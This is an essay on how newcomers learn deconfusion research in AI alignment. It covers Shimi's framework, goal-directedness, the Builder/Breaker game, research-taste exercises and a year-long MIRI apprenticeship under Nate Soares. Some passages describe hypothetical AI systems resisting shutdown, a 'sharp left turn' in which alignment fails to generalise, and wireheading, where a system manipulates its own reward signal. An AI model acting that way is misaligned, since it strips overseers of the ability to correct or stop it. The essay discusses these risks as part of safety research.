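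If the terms a researcher needs for a handle keep turning out to be confused too, the researcher needs a new **language**, a set of terms for building handles. Shimi's examples include Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and the vocabulary of base optimizers and mesa-optimizers. A **translation** connects a confusing idea to a better-understood field so that researchers can use its results. Shimi knew of no example in AI alignment. Flint's definition of an optimizing system may come close, since mathematicians already had a theory of attractors.

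Each product can be tested. A handle should fit the original intuitions and help with the application, and a translation has to pass the same tests. A language should let people build the handles they wanted it for. Shimi argues that deconfusion is therefore easier to falsify than most formal fundamental research, because critics have something fixed to attack and a stated use to judge it by.

The test of usefulness improves on Soares's "abstract arguments", at least when the researcher names a specific use beforehand. The test of fit is weaker because someone who starts with contradictory intuitions will have to give some of them up. When a definition violates an intuition, either the definition or the intuition may be wrong.

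One reader proposed a stricter test, arguing that someone who has really stopped being confused about a property should be able to write a mathematical model or computer program that has it. Shimi agreed that complete deconfusion would allow this, but thought many uses don't require it.

Shimi had planned to present the account as a deconfusion of "deconfusion". After talking with Soares, he agreed that it didn't deserve the name, because it had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do and so did not meet its own test of usefulness.

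### How a use narrows the choice: goal-directedness

Shimi's main example was goal-directedness, which roughly means trying to achieve something. Many arguments about the dangers of AI assume that advanced systems will be goal-directed. Shimi originally wanted to define the term from philosophical intuitions, since those arguments rest on the same intuitions. Shimi (2021) retracted this view in *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* after John Wentworth pressed him on it. He wrote that he had slowed himself down by following tangents with no way to check whether they mattered.

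He named four uses for the idea, each of which constrains its definition. One is to explain convergent subgoals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal. Another concerns approval-directed systems, which choose the actions an overseer would approve of.

| Use | What a definition has to do |
|---|---|
| Explain convergent subgoals | Give a low rating to any system that couldn't develop them |
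| Stop assuming that AI systems act optimally | Include systems that are only competent, but not every system |
| Put inner alignment on firmer ground | Include all mesa-optimizers, and only systems that raise the same dangers |
| Compare approval-directed systems with pure maximizers | Rate approval-directed systems lower |

These constraints can eliminate a definition quickly. Suppose someone proposes that a system is goal-directed if it always takes the best possible action for its goal. AlphaGo doesn't play perfect Go, and an average chess player is obviously trying to win, so the definition leaves out systems it should include. If the goal can be anything, the definition includes everything, since even a brick acts perfectly if its goal is to lie still. This failure suggests that the definition should concern how a system tries, not how well it succeeds, as Shimi also suspected.

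Requiring an internal search, as Hubinger and colleagues do for mesa-optimizers, would exclude the brick. But Shimi expects some dangerous goal-directed systems to have no explicit goal and do no such search, so he wants a broader definition.

The uses also suggest work a beginner could start straight away. For each convergent subgoal, they can list systems that have it and systems that don't, then look for what the first group has in common.

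Shimi's choice of uses was less mechanical. He had to know the alignment literature to pick them. He shared Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah's intuition that approval-directed systems should count as less goal-directed, but he couldn't explain convincingly why. If that intuition is wrong, the last row of the table would rule out a correct definition. Shimi also accepts any use, including curiosity, so a newcomer who can't tell which problem matters may not be able to tell which use matters.

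Wentworth's advice to work from several uses reduces the harm from choosing a bad one. He seldom expects a good result from fewer than three, and compares them to the bearings that fix a point on a map. He looks for uses that feel as different as possible while still seeming to involve the same thing. This is practical advice, but judging whether they involve the same thing relies on the intuition that the exercise is meant to sharpen.

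Researchers have still not settled on a definition of goal-directedness. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, posted a day after the four uses, Shimi argued that people really care about a range of behaviours, some of which matter for safety. In 2024, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, gave a formal measure and algorithms for computing it. Among other things, it measures how far a system's behaviour is directed at a known utility function, a numerical score for outcomes.

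In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examined attempts to find goals in a system's behaviour and internal states, and concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If they are right, Shimi's approach might still produce a definition that works for one purpose, but a newcomer who hoped to discover what goal-directedness really is would have chosen the wrong problem.

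### Precision that loses the question

In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, Shimi (2021) had already described another of his mistakes. An informal argument can seem convincing one day and wrong the next, he writes, which makes mathematics very appealing. A researcher rushes to a mathematical definition, starts proving things about it, and forgets to check whether it still describes the original idea. Wentworth had caught Shimi doing this with goal-directedness.

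For example, someone might define a goal-directed system as one whose every step brings it closer to its goal. This definition is precise and has provable consequences, such as that the system never returns to a place it has left. But a person who walks around a wall to reach a door moves away from the door for a while, so the definition excludes them. The proofs are correct, but they are not about goal-directedness. Now that AI systems can prove theorems quickly, a researcher could collect a dozen such results before noticing the problem with the definition.

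Another trap is to judge a definition as a mathematician would, by its sophistication, elegance or generality. An elegant definition that leaves out something important is at best a simplified model. Shimi points out that some of the best work of this kind uses fairly basic tools. Garrabrant's work on time and causality, for instance, needs only set theory and basic probability. Infra-Bayesianism may be an exception. Newcomers who don't know that basic tools are often enough may spend years preparing for problems that need only undergraduate mathematics.

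Shimi collected some safeguards from other researchers. One is to distrust the certainty that a clean definition produces. Another is to run Gary Klein's premortem on the definition, which Shimi did by looking for cases where his own definition could barely distinguish a goal from its opposite. A third is to build several toy models that contradict one another, which makes it hard to get attached to any of them.

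A beginner could follow all of these, but Garrabrant's own practice is harder to copy. He told Shimi that he keeps an idea vague until everything crystallizes into its final form. Someone without Garrabrant's ability might wait a long time and still have only a vague idea.

Shimi adds that his advice could harm people from philosophy or most of the social sciences, who should probably build more mathematical models. Wentworth (2022), in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, also describes two opposite mistakes. Some people stay abstract and never turn an idea into anything they could measure or test, while others settle on an ad hoc definition too soon. Newcomers can guess from their training which mistake they are more likely to make. That helps them watch for it, but it doesn't tell them whether it is too early to formalize a particular idea.

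### Builder and Breaker

Shimi's method starts after someone has chosen an idea to clarify. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) describes a way to find that idea. Demski adapts a game from a report on how to get AI systems to reveal what they know. A Builder proposes a plan, and a Breaker looks for cases in which it fails. Demski sees them as partners, and one person can play both roles.

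Players write a plausible plan, in plain English, for avoiding an AI catastrophe, then ask which terms they would have to define to fill in the details or judge whether the plan works. They try to define those terms and see whether the definitions depend on other confusing ideas. Demski says that words like "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs" keep coming up when people do this, and that confusion about them seems to be holding up progress.

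This gives newcomers more guidance than the 2018 statement did on which terms to clarify. A term is worth clarifying if a plan can't proceed without it. Demski recommends starting with the whole alignment problem. Researchers have named many smaller problems, but no plan connects them all, so someone who solves one can't be confident that the solution will help solve the whole. He doesn't object to people studying an idea out of curiosity.

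Demski also uses the game to clear up a common misunderstanding about wireheading, in which an AI system manipulates its own reward signal. When alignment researchers bring it up, as they often do, they are raising a Breaker's objection, not claiming to be sure that it will happen. Reward can't rule out a system that cares about the signal itself, so a reliable plan needs some other reason to expect that this won't happen.

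Suppose two people play a short round with a definition of agency. They want to know which AI systems might stop people from switching them off, and think the answer depends on which ones are agents. The Builder proposes that an agent is anything that reliably brings about a particular outcome. The Breaker points to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 degrees in most weather but will never stop anyone from unplugging it.

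The Builder adds that an agent must find another way when its usual way fails. If the heater breaks, a thermostat keeps sending the same signal, whereas a cold person might light a fire. The Breaker replies that a chess program finds a new attack when its opponent blocks the old one, but it doesn't resist being unplugged either. The chess program is a better counterexample than the thermostat because it defeats any definition that considers only how flexibly a system pursues an outcome. Demski wants Breakers to look for objections like this, which rule out as many similar proposals as possible.

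So the Builder requires an agent to reason about the world that contains its plug, not only about a chessboard. The Breaker asks what it means to "reason about the world", and without looking for it, they have reached the phrase that Soares found so hard to explain in 2018.

The Breaker might instead have pointed to a simple computer virus that copies itself onto thousands of machines. It is very hard to switch off, but it can do only one thing, so the Builder's second definition would miss it. The Builder could widen the definition or decide that viruses are a separate problem. The rules of the game don't settle which the Builder should do, or when to stop adding conditions and start again. A definition with a special condition for every counterexample would pass every test so far without explaining anything.

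Demski's sign of progress is that the Breaker has only small technical objections left. The informal plan is then probably plausible, and it is time to make it more precise. This sign is less reliable when the Breaker is a beginner rather than a good one, because a beginner may have only small objections after missing a large one.

In the comments, one reader objected that the game encourages people to treat speculative dangers as certain. Suppose developers take a network that has learned by imitating data and reward it for approaching a diamond. A Breaker says the network might come to care about the reward process rather than diamonds. The Builder then designs an elaborate scheme to prevent this, when an experiment might have shown that the simple method works under the right conditions. After several rounds, the players could be working on strange problems that have little to do with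 real AI systems.

Demski answered that the Builder can argue back, and that players should return to abandoned ideas when the alternatives look worse. He suspected the fault lay in how people played, not in the game. He may be right, but playing well then includes judging how much weight a counterexample deserves, which is a large part of research taste.

### Exercises for research taste

Chris Olah, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, tried to train this ability directly. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) describes ways for researchers to get much more feedback on their taste than finished projects provide, though the feedback is of lower quality.

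In the first exercise, researchers write down a list of ideas, ask a mentor they respect to rate each one from 1 to 10, and discuss any ratings they still disagree with after some thought. They can also watch how their own ideas turn out when other people try them. Olah admits that it can be unpleasant to see someone else publish your idea, but you get the feedback without doing the work. He also recommends asking researchers how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and writing down where one's own community has had bad taste in recent years.

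Anyone with access to a mentor could do most of this within a month. But the ratings train people to predict the mentor's judgment, which helps only if that judgment is right. Watching other people try an idea works best when the result is clear, and deconfusion results are often unclear.

Olah also includes advice from other researchers, some of whom disagree with him. The computer scientist Christian Szegedy thought that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice. He thinks the exercises have helped him and occasionally people he has mentored, though he calls himself "hardly an expert" and has not measured the effect.

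He warns more firmly against looking for the perfect problem before doing any research. He suggests helping with someone else's project first, to get to know a subject without committing to it. A newcomer who follows this advice would put off choosing a problem, which is the choice deconfusion is supposed to guide.

People have tried to teach such skills in groups. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, describes a recommended grant of $111,757 for a project Salamon proposed at the Center for Applied Rationality. She planned a workshop to train 45 promising AI students and postdocs in the thinking skills most relevant to alignment, partly because research had shown that even very intelligent people are prone to biases. The summary mentions no test of whether the students would later choose better problems.

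*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) describes a more specific method, in which a Builder proposes a safety plan and a Breaker looks for flaws in it. Scientists usually develop taste by finding out that they were wrong, but nobody can yet test a safety plan on an AI system more capable than any human. Repeated rounds of the exercise are meant to replace that experience. In the paper's example, the Builder proposes an "oracle", an AI system that only makes predictions and so has no reason to act against anyone. The Breaker points out that a rival laboratory might build a more dangerous system six months later. The Builder then proposes using the oracle to predict which research programmes would end in catastrophe and how to persuade people to stop them.

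After enough rounds, the same flaws should start to recur, which shows the player where the hard parts are. The exercise includes instructions for people who can't think of a plan, find a flaw or repair one. A beginner could complete it, but a player who finds no flaws in a plan can't tell whether it has none or they have missed them. In that case, the instructions are to consider other kinds of failure and ask other people for criticism.

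### The textbook

In 2021, Shimi hoped his account would lead to "a sort of textbook of deconfusion", though he said he was far from having one. He also wanted to collect open problems for newcomers. LessWrong's index of writing on deconfusion, last edited in May 2026, lists several dozen posts but no textbook.

The nearest thing to a written method may be a series of posts by Shimi, in *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*, which analyses how particular alignment results came to support their conclusions. Working backwards from finished results suits a textbook, but it teaches people to understand someone else's choice of problem rather than make their own.

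Shimi later worked on research methods with two colleagues, Teixeira and Clothiaux, at Conjecture, an AI safety company. In *Methodological Therapy*, they explain that they put established researchers first because their team was small and they expected that tools for experienced people would later help them make tools for newcomers. In *A Methodologist's Apology*, a post on his blog about methods, Shimi was still asking why approaches that succeed in one field fail on open problems such as alignment. He acknowledged that there might not be a single coherent answer.

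*confusion isn't going away* argues against imagining that deconfusion approaches some final state, so perhaps a finished textbook is the wrong thing to hope for. But this wouldn't prevent someone from writing a useful manual, since people teach many subjects that will never be complete.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of "Logical Induction", is more pessimistic. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), he tells newcomers that they can't learn what the problems are by reading, because "There's no list." Demski and Garrabrant had published something close to a list seven years earlier, so Benson-Tilsen presumably doubts that such lists state the important problems well. He recommends playing Builder and Breaker five or ten times as much as one otherwise would, mainly on complete plans for safe AI. He warns that people who work only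 on components won't learn to spot shell games, in which a plan seems to work because the hard part is always somewhere else.

A newcomer with these texts can therefore collect contradictory uses of a word, choose three different applications for the idea behind it, write a definition and try to break it. They might well discover within a week that the definition is bad. But the texts don't explain what to do if the definition survives, or how to choose which intuition to give up when two conflict. They also don't explain how to judge whether the original plan was realistic enough for its vague terms to matter.

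At those points the advice is mostly to consult someone with more experience, though opinions differ on how much to trust that person. Olah begins with a mentor's ratings, whereas Benson-Tilsen wants newcomers to defer as little as possible. Benson-Tilsen advises mentors to be firm but as abstract as they can, so that students work out new ways of thinking for themselves. He says he has tried to mentor a number of people, "with unknown success".

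## Six junior researchers learning from Nate Soares, 2022–2023

Newcomers to deconfusion need someone more experienced to ask about what the written advice doesn't cover. In September 2022, three junior researchers at MIRI, Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa, began a year of learning from Nate Soares. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined them around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen in May. Soares had written the 2018 statement on deconfusion and had worked on these problems since at least 2014, so he was an obvious person to learn from if the skill can be learned through apprenticeship.

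Most of what outsiders know about that year comes from a written conversation, *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Two LessWrong users, Bird Concept and Raemon, questioned Kwa. Gillen, Hebbar and Barnett then added their own accounts, and Soares replied after skimming parts of the conversation. Lucassen and Larsen did not take part.

### How the arrangement began

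As Soares remembered it, Hebbar had shown him some attempts to think concretely about one particular danger from AI. The arguments didn't persuade Soares, but they were more concrete than what he usually saw. Hebbar then asked him to mentor a small group. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much attention, so they settled for his occasional help, which neither thought ideal.

Soares talked with the team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. Kwa would have preferred short weekly meetings, but Soares said these would be more taxing for him.

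The team had little research experience. Barnett had a master's degree in physics. Nobody else had done research for more than a year and a half, and many had only been through MATS, a programme that introduces people to alignment research. According to SERI MATS, as it was then called, its winter 2022 cohort had six weeks of online training and then two months in person, with Soares and Hebbar among the mentors.

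The application questions for working with those two, reproduced in the October 2022 post *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*, give an idea of what they were looking for. In one, the applicant has a computer with unlimited speed and memory and must design an AI system that would try to make as much diamond as possible, a much simpler goal that stands in for human values. The design should ideally be in detailed pseudocode, and the question includes a warning that descriptions in words often hide the hard part. The applicant must also write down every difficulty they notice, whether or not they can solve it.

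This is close to the exercise Soares described in 2016, in which MIRI's researchers imagined designing an aligned system on a computer the size of Jupiter. Larsen and Lucassen came to the team from MATS, so these apprentices were not a random sample of newcomers, and at least some had probably shown that they could notice confusion before Soares taught them anything.

Kwa joined because he was impressed by Hebbar and was betting on an unlikely but very good outcome from Hebbar's work with Soares. He thought everybody else might be studying cognition badly and this team could do it properly. He was sure they would have done no better without Soares, because then nothing would have set them apart from other junior researchers.

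### From the sharp left turn to idealized cognition

Hebbar had been thinking about the "sharp left turn", a danger Soares had described in *A central AI alignment problem* earlier in 2022. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and other simulated settings. It teaches a system to let certain characters remove it from a game, to leave the landscape intact in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. This works, and OpenMind decides that alignment is easy. Then the system starts to perform well in areas far from its training, such as physics or bioengineering, and the good behaviour doesn't carry over.

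Soares expects this because many different tasks teach the same general lessons about accurate thinking, and those lessons hold everywhere, whereas nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards what its developers want. Once the system can reason well, it will also see that being switched off would interfere with almost any goal. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI.

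The team began by asking how various alignment plans would break under a sharp left turn and whether anyone could repair them. Barnett recalled that they had thought of eventually writing an equivalent of "Risks from Learned Optimization" on the subject, but they never did. Kwa came to see the sharp left turn as an observation that capabilities will generalize farther than alignment under certain conditions, together with a prediction that real AI systems will meet those conditions, rather than as a well-defined failure. Soares's post had once seemed vague to him. By the end of the year it seemed perfectly natural, though he still gave less than an 80% chance that it was basically true.

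According to Barnett, the team next tried to understand Soares's picture of the problem. This led them to a new goal, understanding idealized cognition, meaning how a mind that chooses actions for their consequences would work in its simplest form. Barnett had the impression that Soares later believed this had been the goal from the start, but Barnett didn't remember it that way, and thought the team would have chosen better work early on if they had known.

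### Two intuitions in tension

Kwa reported that much of Soares's method was to find two conflicting intuitions, one suggesting that something is possible and the other that it is impossible. The researcher then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the conflict goes away.

Kwa had heard that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI worked in a similar way on inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. Theorems show that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine this. Someone who loses every game of chess might be a bad player trying to win or a superb one trying to lose. Yet in practice, anyone watching has a good idea which it is. The Center's researchers soon moved on from this tension to ordinary theory and experiments. Kwa's team never reached that stage, and he guessed that the Center's problem had been simpler.

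In the comments, Kwa gave an example from rocket engines that burn hydrogen with oxygen. The mixture releases the most energy per kilogram at eight kilograms of oxygen to one of hydrogen, because that leaves nothing unburned. Engineers still add extra hydrogen, because it makes the exhaust faster even though the mixture releases less energy. One reader calculated that a four-to-one mixture releases about 10% less energy, but the same mass of exhaust contains 80% more molecules, so they are lighter on average. The eight-to-one mixture also wastes energy because it burns hotter, and the heat breaks up some of the steam. The reader roughly estimated exhaust speeds of 4,600 metres per second with the extra hydrogen and 3,800 without. A second reader agreed that the extra hydrogen helps but put more weight on the lightness of the gas.

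Kwa could find a good tension in rocketry, where measurements support one side and well-tested physics seems to support the other. He found it much harder in agent foundations, where the intuitions his teammates shared seemed to him either dumb or inscrutable.

The team practised on the problem of free will. Suppose Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve. Asher felt able to swerve, which suggests that Asher could have. But if the universe is deterministic, the past had already settled that Asher would drive on, which suggests that Asher could not have swerved. Kwa thought people were using the word "could" in two ways, and he didn't see an exciting conflict.

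He later explained what he thought this reaction missed. Someone who picks one meaning of "could" and declares a winner discards one of the intuitions. Separating the two meanings and declaring both sides right also loses the tension between the intuitions, and is no better than arguing about whether a taco is a sandwich. As Kwa understood it, Soares was claiming that a person can hold on to both intuitions long enough to lay out the assumptions behind each, and end up inventing a new decision theory.

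The five-and-ten problem makes this claim easier to believe. The program in that problem is as deterministic as Asher's universe and can prove which bill it will take, but to choose well it still has to consider what would happen if it took the other one. It needs a sense of "could" that still applies when it knows what it will do. One reader of the dialogue similarly said that Kwa's two meanings left out a third, about what would happen if Asher did swerve. Kwa's response was reasonable for a puzzle about words, but it missed a question about how to build an agent, and a newcomer couldn't tell from the story of the cliff that this question is there.

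Kwa felt much more competent at working through a tension once somebody had found it. He thought this was mostly normal research, made harder by having few examples of the systems in question, and that standard advice on solving mathematical problems applied. Finding a tension is the step where the researcher chooses the problem, and Kwa never learned to do it himself or really knew how Soares did it.

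### From a vague worry to a known problem

Gillen gave a fuller example of the work. He wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with an agent that represented the world as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on those that point to it.

Suppose a gardening robot wants to keep a plant alive. In its net, rain affects soil moisture, and soil moisture affects whether the plant lives. If the robot learns how the soil drains, it can model the link between rain and moisture in more detail without changing the variable "the plant is alive", so its goal still refers to the same thing. An agent like AIXI lacks this advantage because each of its hypotheses is a separate program, and a goal defined in terms of one program may mean nothing in another.

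Barnett then pointed out that Gillen's agent didn't seem able to plan to gather evidence. The gardening robot shows why this is hard. Suppose the soil is equally likely to be wet or dry, and that watering saves a plant in dry soil but drowns one in wet soil. Watering and not watering each work half the time, while checking a moisture meter and then deciding works every time. But a robot that compares only fixed sequences of actions will find no benefit in checking, because "check, then water" also works half the time. To see the benefit, it has to expect to act differently after each reading.

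With one meter and two possible readings, the robot could decide in advance what to do in each case. It can't do that for thousands of possible observations, so it has to predict what its own planning will conclude later. Its model of the world then needs to include a model of that planning.

The team had arrived at some of MIRI's old problems without intending to. An agent that predicts its own future reasoning has to deal with logical uncertainty. It also has to deal with Vingean reflection, because its later self will know more than it does now. Gillen said this gave him a lot more understanding of, and respect for, the research on both problems.

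They repeated the cycle several times, patching the model, trying it on a concrete problem and finding the next thing it couldn't do. They fixed a few failures but left many unfixed, and Gillen said that none of the insights was new to other people. The team only sketched most versions on paper, but could have programmed them because the world model was small enough. Gillen found it hardest to make a model that was simple enough to work through by hand but still captured the intuition he cared about. Problems usually felt small and easy to patch until he tried to fix them.

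This counts in favour of MIRI's choice of problems. A researcher who only wanted an agent with a stable goal was forced, step by step, towards questions MIRI had picked years earlier, and an outsider can follow each step. The evidence isn't independent, though, since the team had spent months trying to see the problem as Soares did. A newcomer taking this route would also have had to work their way to the problem of logical uncertainty before learning that it matters.

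### Four participants and their mentor

Kwa was underwhelmed by the year's output and found the research frustrating. The team would examine a problem, decide it was intractable or not what they wanted, and abandon it after a few days to a few months. He felt they learned very little from what they abandoned. He had learned to think more concretely about cognition, which he took to be the main skill Soares was trying to teach. But he wanted concrete problems, and around March 2023, when he realized the project wasn't producing enough of them, he cut his time to a quarter.

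When Kwa asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction, they came up with a couple of ideas. One was an interpretable program for working out what a pronoun refers to in sentences where that takes common sense. Kwa worked on these ideas on and off for months without much progress, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about them. Soares remembered telling Kwa to follow his own curiosity and learn from the results. He said that if he saw a way to solve alignment by experimenting on a small language model, he would be doing it himself.

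Gillen said he had learned more in his months with the team than in any other part of his life, although the project failed to solve any part of alignment. Kwa's complaint about concrete problems puzzled him, because a large part of what they were there to learn was how to turn a vague confusion into a concrete problem, and he thought they had done this quite a few times. He especially valued the last few months, when Soares looked at the team's research and pointed out where it was going wrong.

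Barnett's view fell between these two. The team often lost several months on work that Soares didn't think was promising, which Barnett thought was avoidable. Barnett suspected that Soares kept quiet either to test their research taste or because he believed that telling people what to do goes badly. At the end of the year, Barnett could say how Soares would expect an alignment proposal to fail, and felt like "much less of an idiot" about the subject.

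Hebbar wrote only a short note. At the end of June 2023, Hebbar had started on a direction that "definitely wouldn't have happened" without Soares, and was still somewhat excited about it. The problem was far from formally defined, but it felt concrete enough to work on. Hebbar added that work on an unformalized problem depends on having a particular intuition, so one person may be able to make progress without being able to convey that intuition to anyone else.

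Soares seems to hold a similar view of research in general. John Wentworth, who mentored in MATS in the summer of 2022, reported this view in *MATS Models* but warned that the wording was his own. On this view, turning an intuition into a proof involves at most two people, and the second only helps the first explain the intuition. The second person asks for examples and repeats the idea back but offers no ideas, because a vague intuition is easily destroyed and replaced by a different one. If this is right, a mentor who supplies directions may damage the intuition the student is trying to develop. A team of six would also have to split up for the most important part of the work.

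In a brief reply in the dialogue, Soares said he thought much of what had gone badly followed from the original compromise, and that without this background it looked more like a series of unforced errors. He also felt something was off in the complaint about concrete problems, and said his own hopes had not been driving the project.

The accounts differ partly because the researchers were most involved at different times. Barnett noticed a step change around June 2023, when the team understood what Soares wanted from them and began trying to learn specific research methods. Hebbar's new direction began the same month. Gillen joined only in May and so saw mostly the better months, whereas Kwa went part-time in March and had done most of his work before things improved.

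### Whether early deconfusion is worth the effort

By the end, Kwa doubted that the field should invest much in the earliest stage of deconfusion. He cited biology in the 1940s and 1950s, when brilliant people tried to work out from first principles how heredity works. John von Neumann got as far as reasoning that hereditary information must be digital. X-ray images of crystals then led to the structure of DNA, which explained far more. Kwa also thought that physicists would have discovered relativity easily with modern observations, such as the drift of clocks on satellites.

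A reader called aysja, who had studied neuroscience in college and graduate school, disagreed at length. Neuroscientists have collected finer and finer data for a century, yet many of them still say the field barely understands anything. aysja thought this was because researchers need theory to know which facts to collect. When aysja wanted to know whether the whole cortex runs the same algorithm, an enormous literature on its structure was almost no help, because nobody knew how structure relates to function. aysja also thought the history of DNA had left out the role of theory. In 1944 Erwin Schrödinger argued that the hereditary material must be stable, like a crystal, but must not repeat itself, or it could carry no information. Francis Crick and James Watson credited this idea with guiding their search.

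Aysja also thought that once people have a new concept, they underrate how hard it was to find. Charles Darwin already knew that breeders change animals by selecting among them, but he still needed more than a year to see that selection could also happen in nature.

Kwa conceded several points. He tentatively accepted that he had been wrong about relativity. Hendrik Lorentz had worked out the key equations between 1892 and 1904, but they didn't become a theory until Einstein's work in 1905. Kwa also agreed that Schrödinger's idea seemed important, and that good theory guides experiments early in a field's life. He still thought that biologists don't need deconfusion to cure cancer, since they already know that it has many varied mechanisms.

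Neither of them could say which case AI resembles. Kwa noted that people are still confused about basic concepts like agency, which suggests an early stage where concepts are very useful. But machine learning is a huge field that has achieved impressive things mostly through engineering. He thought people would need theory to align very capable AI even if engineering is enough to build it. He wasn't sure what to make of this.

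Aysja's examples support deconfusion as an aim, but they give little support to the claim that a newcomer can be taught to do it, because both involve experienced scientists. Schrödinger was a Nobel laureate, and Darwin had spent five years collecting specimens on the *Beagle*.

### Learning to build a laser

Sociologists have studied apprenticeship in a setting where anyone could see whether it had worked. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. No one else had run a gas laser above about half that pressure. The following summer Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) reports his interviews at those laboratories and at the North American ones they had learned from.

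Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports. Those who succeeded had visited, called or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. They needed contact with someone who had built one. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser failed.

In a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave an example of what the documents left out. A circuit diagram shows a wire between a capacitor and an electrode, but not its length. The capacitor is big and heavy, so people working from the diagram stood it on the bench. The wire was then too long for the current to rise quickly enough, and the laser didn't work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to raise the capacitor close to the electrode. The builders themselves didn't understand at the time that the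 length mattered.

Contact could also pass on unnecessary requirements. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of its electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossibly difficult. Another had made the shapes roughly with templates and a file, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

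Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, later sorted what people learn from one another in a laboratory into five kinds. An expert may conceal a trick, or journals may have no room for it. Expert and learner may attend to different things, so that the expert doesn't know what needs saying and the learner doesn't know what to ask. Some things, such as how much care to take, can be shown but not described. Experts may do something important without realizing it matters, or have an ability that nobody can put into words, such as a native speaker's command of grammar.

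The paper is about Russian physicists who had measured how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. For about twenty years nobody in the West could match their results. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week, but they still couldn't do it. They succeeded after another week together in 1999, including 90 hours in the laboratory. The Glasgow group said that they had learned patience most of all. They had been accepting a result after a morning of similar readings, whereas the Russian would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

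### Why the year did not produce more

Several of Collins's categories fit the MIRI team. Soares deliberately concealed most of his detailed models of cognition because he thought they might help people build more capable AI. Kwa thought the team would probably have done better with them. The rules on sharing were also confusing. Kwa believed the team needed Soares's approval to share his ideas, which discouraged them from talking to outsiders. Soares later wrote that the team was supposed to follow Hebbar's judgment about confidentiality, not Soares's, and that this might not have been clear to everyone. When the team finally talked to the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, he found enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. But secrecy can't be the main explanation, because Gillen learned a great deal under the same rules and thought they were basically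 reasonable.

During the months that Barnett regretted, Soares and the team seem to have been attending to different things, and they often talked past each other. He once explained a flaw in their proposals by saying that Kwa could be trained to predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves and still not beat grandmasters, an analogy Kwa found unhelpful. Soares also became visibly distressed when he thought they had misunderstood something, so they voiced fewer disagreements and gave him fewer chances to correct them. More frequent contact would probably have helped with this.

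One five-day week in six, at four hours a day, comes to roughly 170 hours of contact with Soares over a year, more than the Glasgow group had with the Russian in their successful week. But the Glasgow group spent their time at the apparatus, where they could watch the Russian work and see at once whether a change had helped. Soares mostly talked with his team, and five weeks could pass before they heard that they were going the wrong way. Gillen says Soares helped most when commenting on research in front of him.

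The problems may also have been too hard for learners. Kwa argued that people who want to improve should practise at a level where they succeed at least half the time, and that the team was nowhere near this. He had come to believe that general research experience matters a lot, and more in this field than in most, because a research direction is useless unless it is both tractable and relevant. Gillen's path supports Kwa, since a simple worry about a stable goal led within a few steps to problems that had occupied MIRI's best mathematicians for years. Earlier cases suggest that easier confusions exist. Hubinger's group, for example, was also inexperienced but mostly needed definitions. Inexperience alone explains less, because Gillen was inexperienced too. He agreed that more experience would have been valuable but said that this is always true.

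That leaves the possibility that nobody can teach the taste for finding a good confusion. Kwa's trouble with the free will exercise and Hebbar's remark about intuitions that don't transfer both suggest this. The change in June 2023 is evidence against it, since several people improved at about the same time, after Soares began showing them specific methods. But they may have improved only at seeing problems as he did. Barnett could now predict Soares's objections but was still trying to work out which of them to believe.

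Collins recalled in the interview that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so everyone knew who had learned to build one. The laboratory that struggled with its electrodes could in principle have tried a banister rail and seen from the laser that precision didn't matter. Collins had meant to study gravitational-wave detectors in the same way but couldn't, because the physicists disagreed about whether a working detector should detect anything. Kwa and Soares's other students also lacked a clear test of success, so they couldn't find out which of Soares's habits they needed and which they could drop.

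Another difference is that every laboratory that passed on the skill of building TEA lasers had a working laser. Soares had theoretical results, including a solution to the original tiling agents problem, but the large programme he helped devise in 2017 had failed, and nobody has yet shown how to align a very capable AI system. His students were learning from an expert at reducing confusion who had not yet shown that reducing it leads to alignment, as he hoped.

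### What the participants did next

Kwa wanted projects with better feedback. He planned to start with clean, tractable problems in computer science and work up to mildly confused concepts. He became the first author of "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (2025), in which the evaluation group METR measured AI systems by how long skilled people take to do the tasks the systems can complete. The work answered an initially vague question with a number that others can check.

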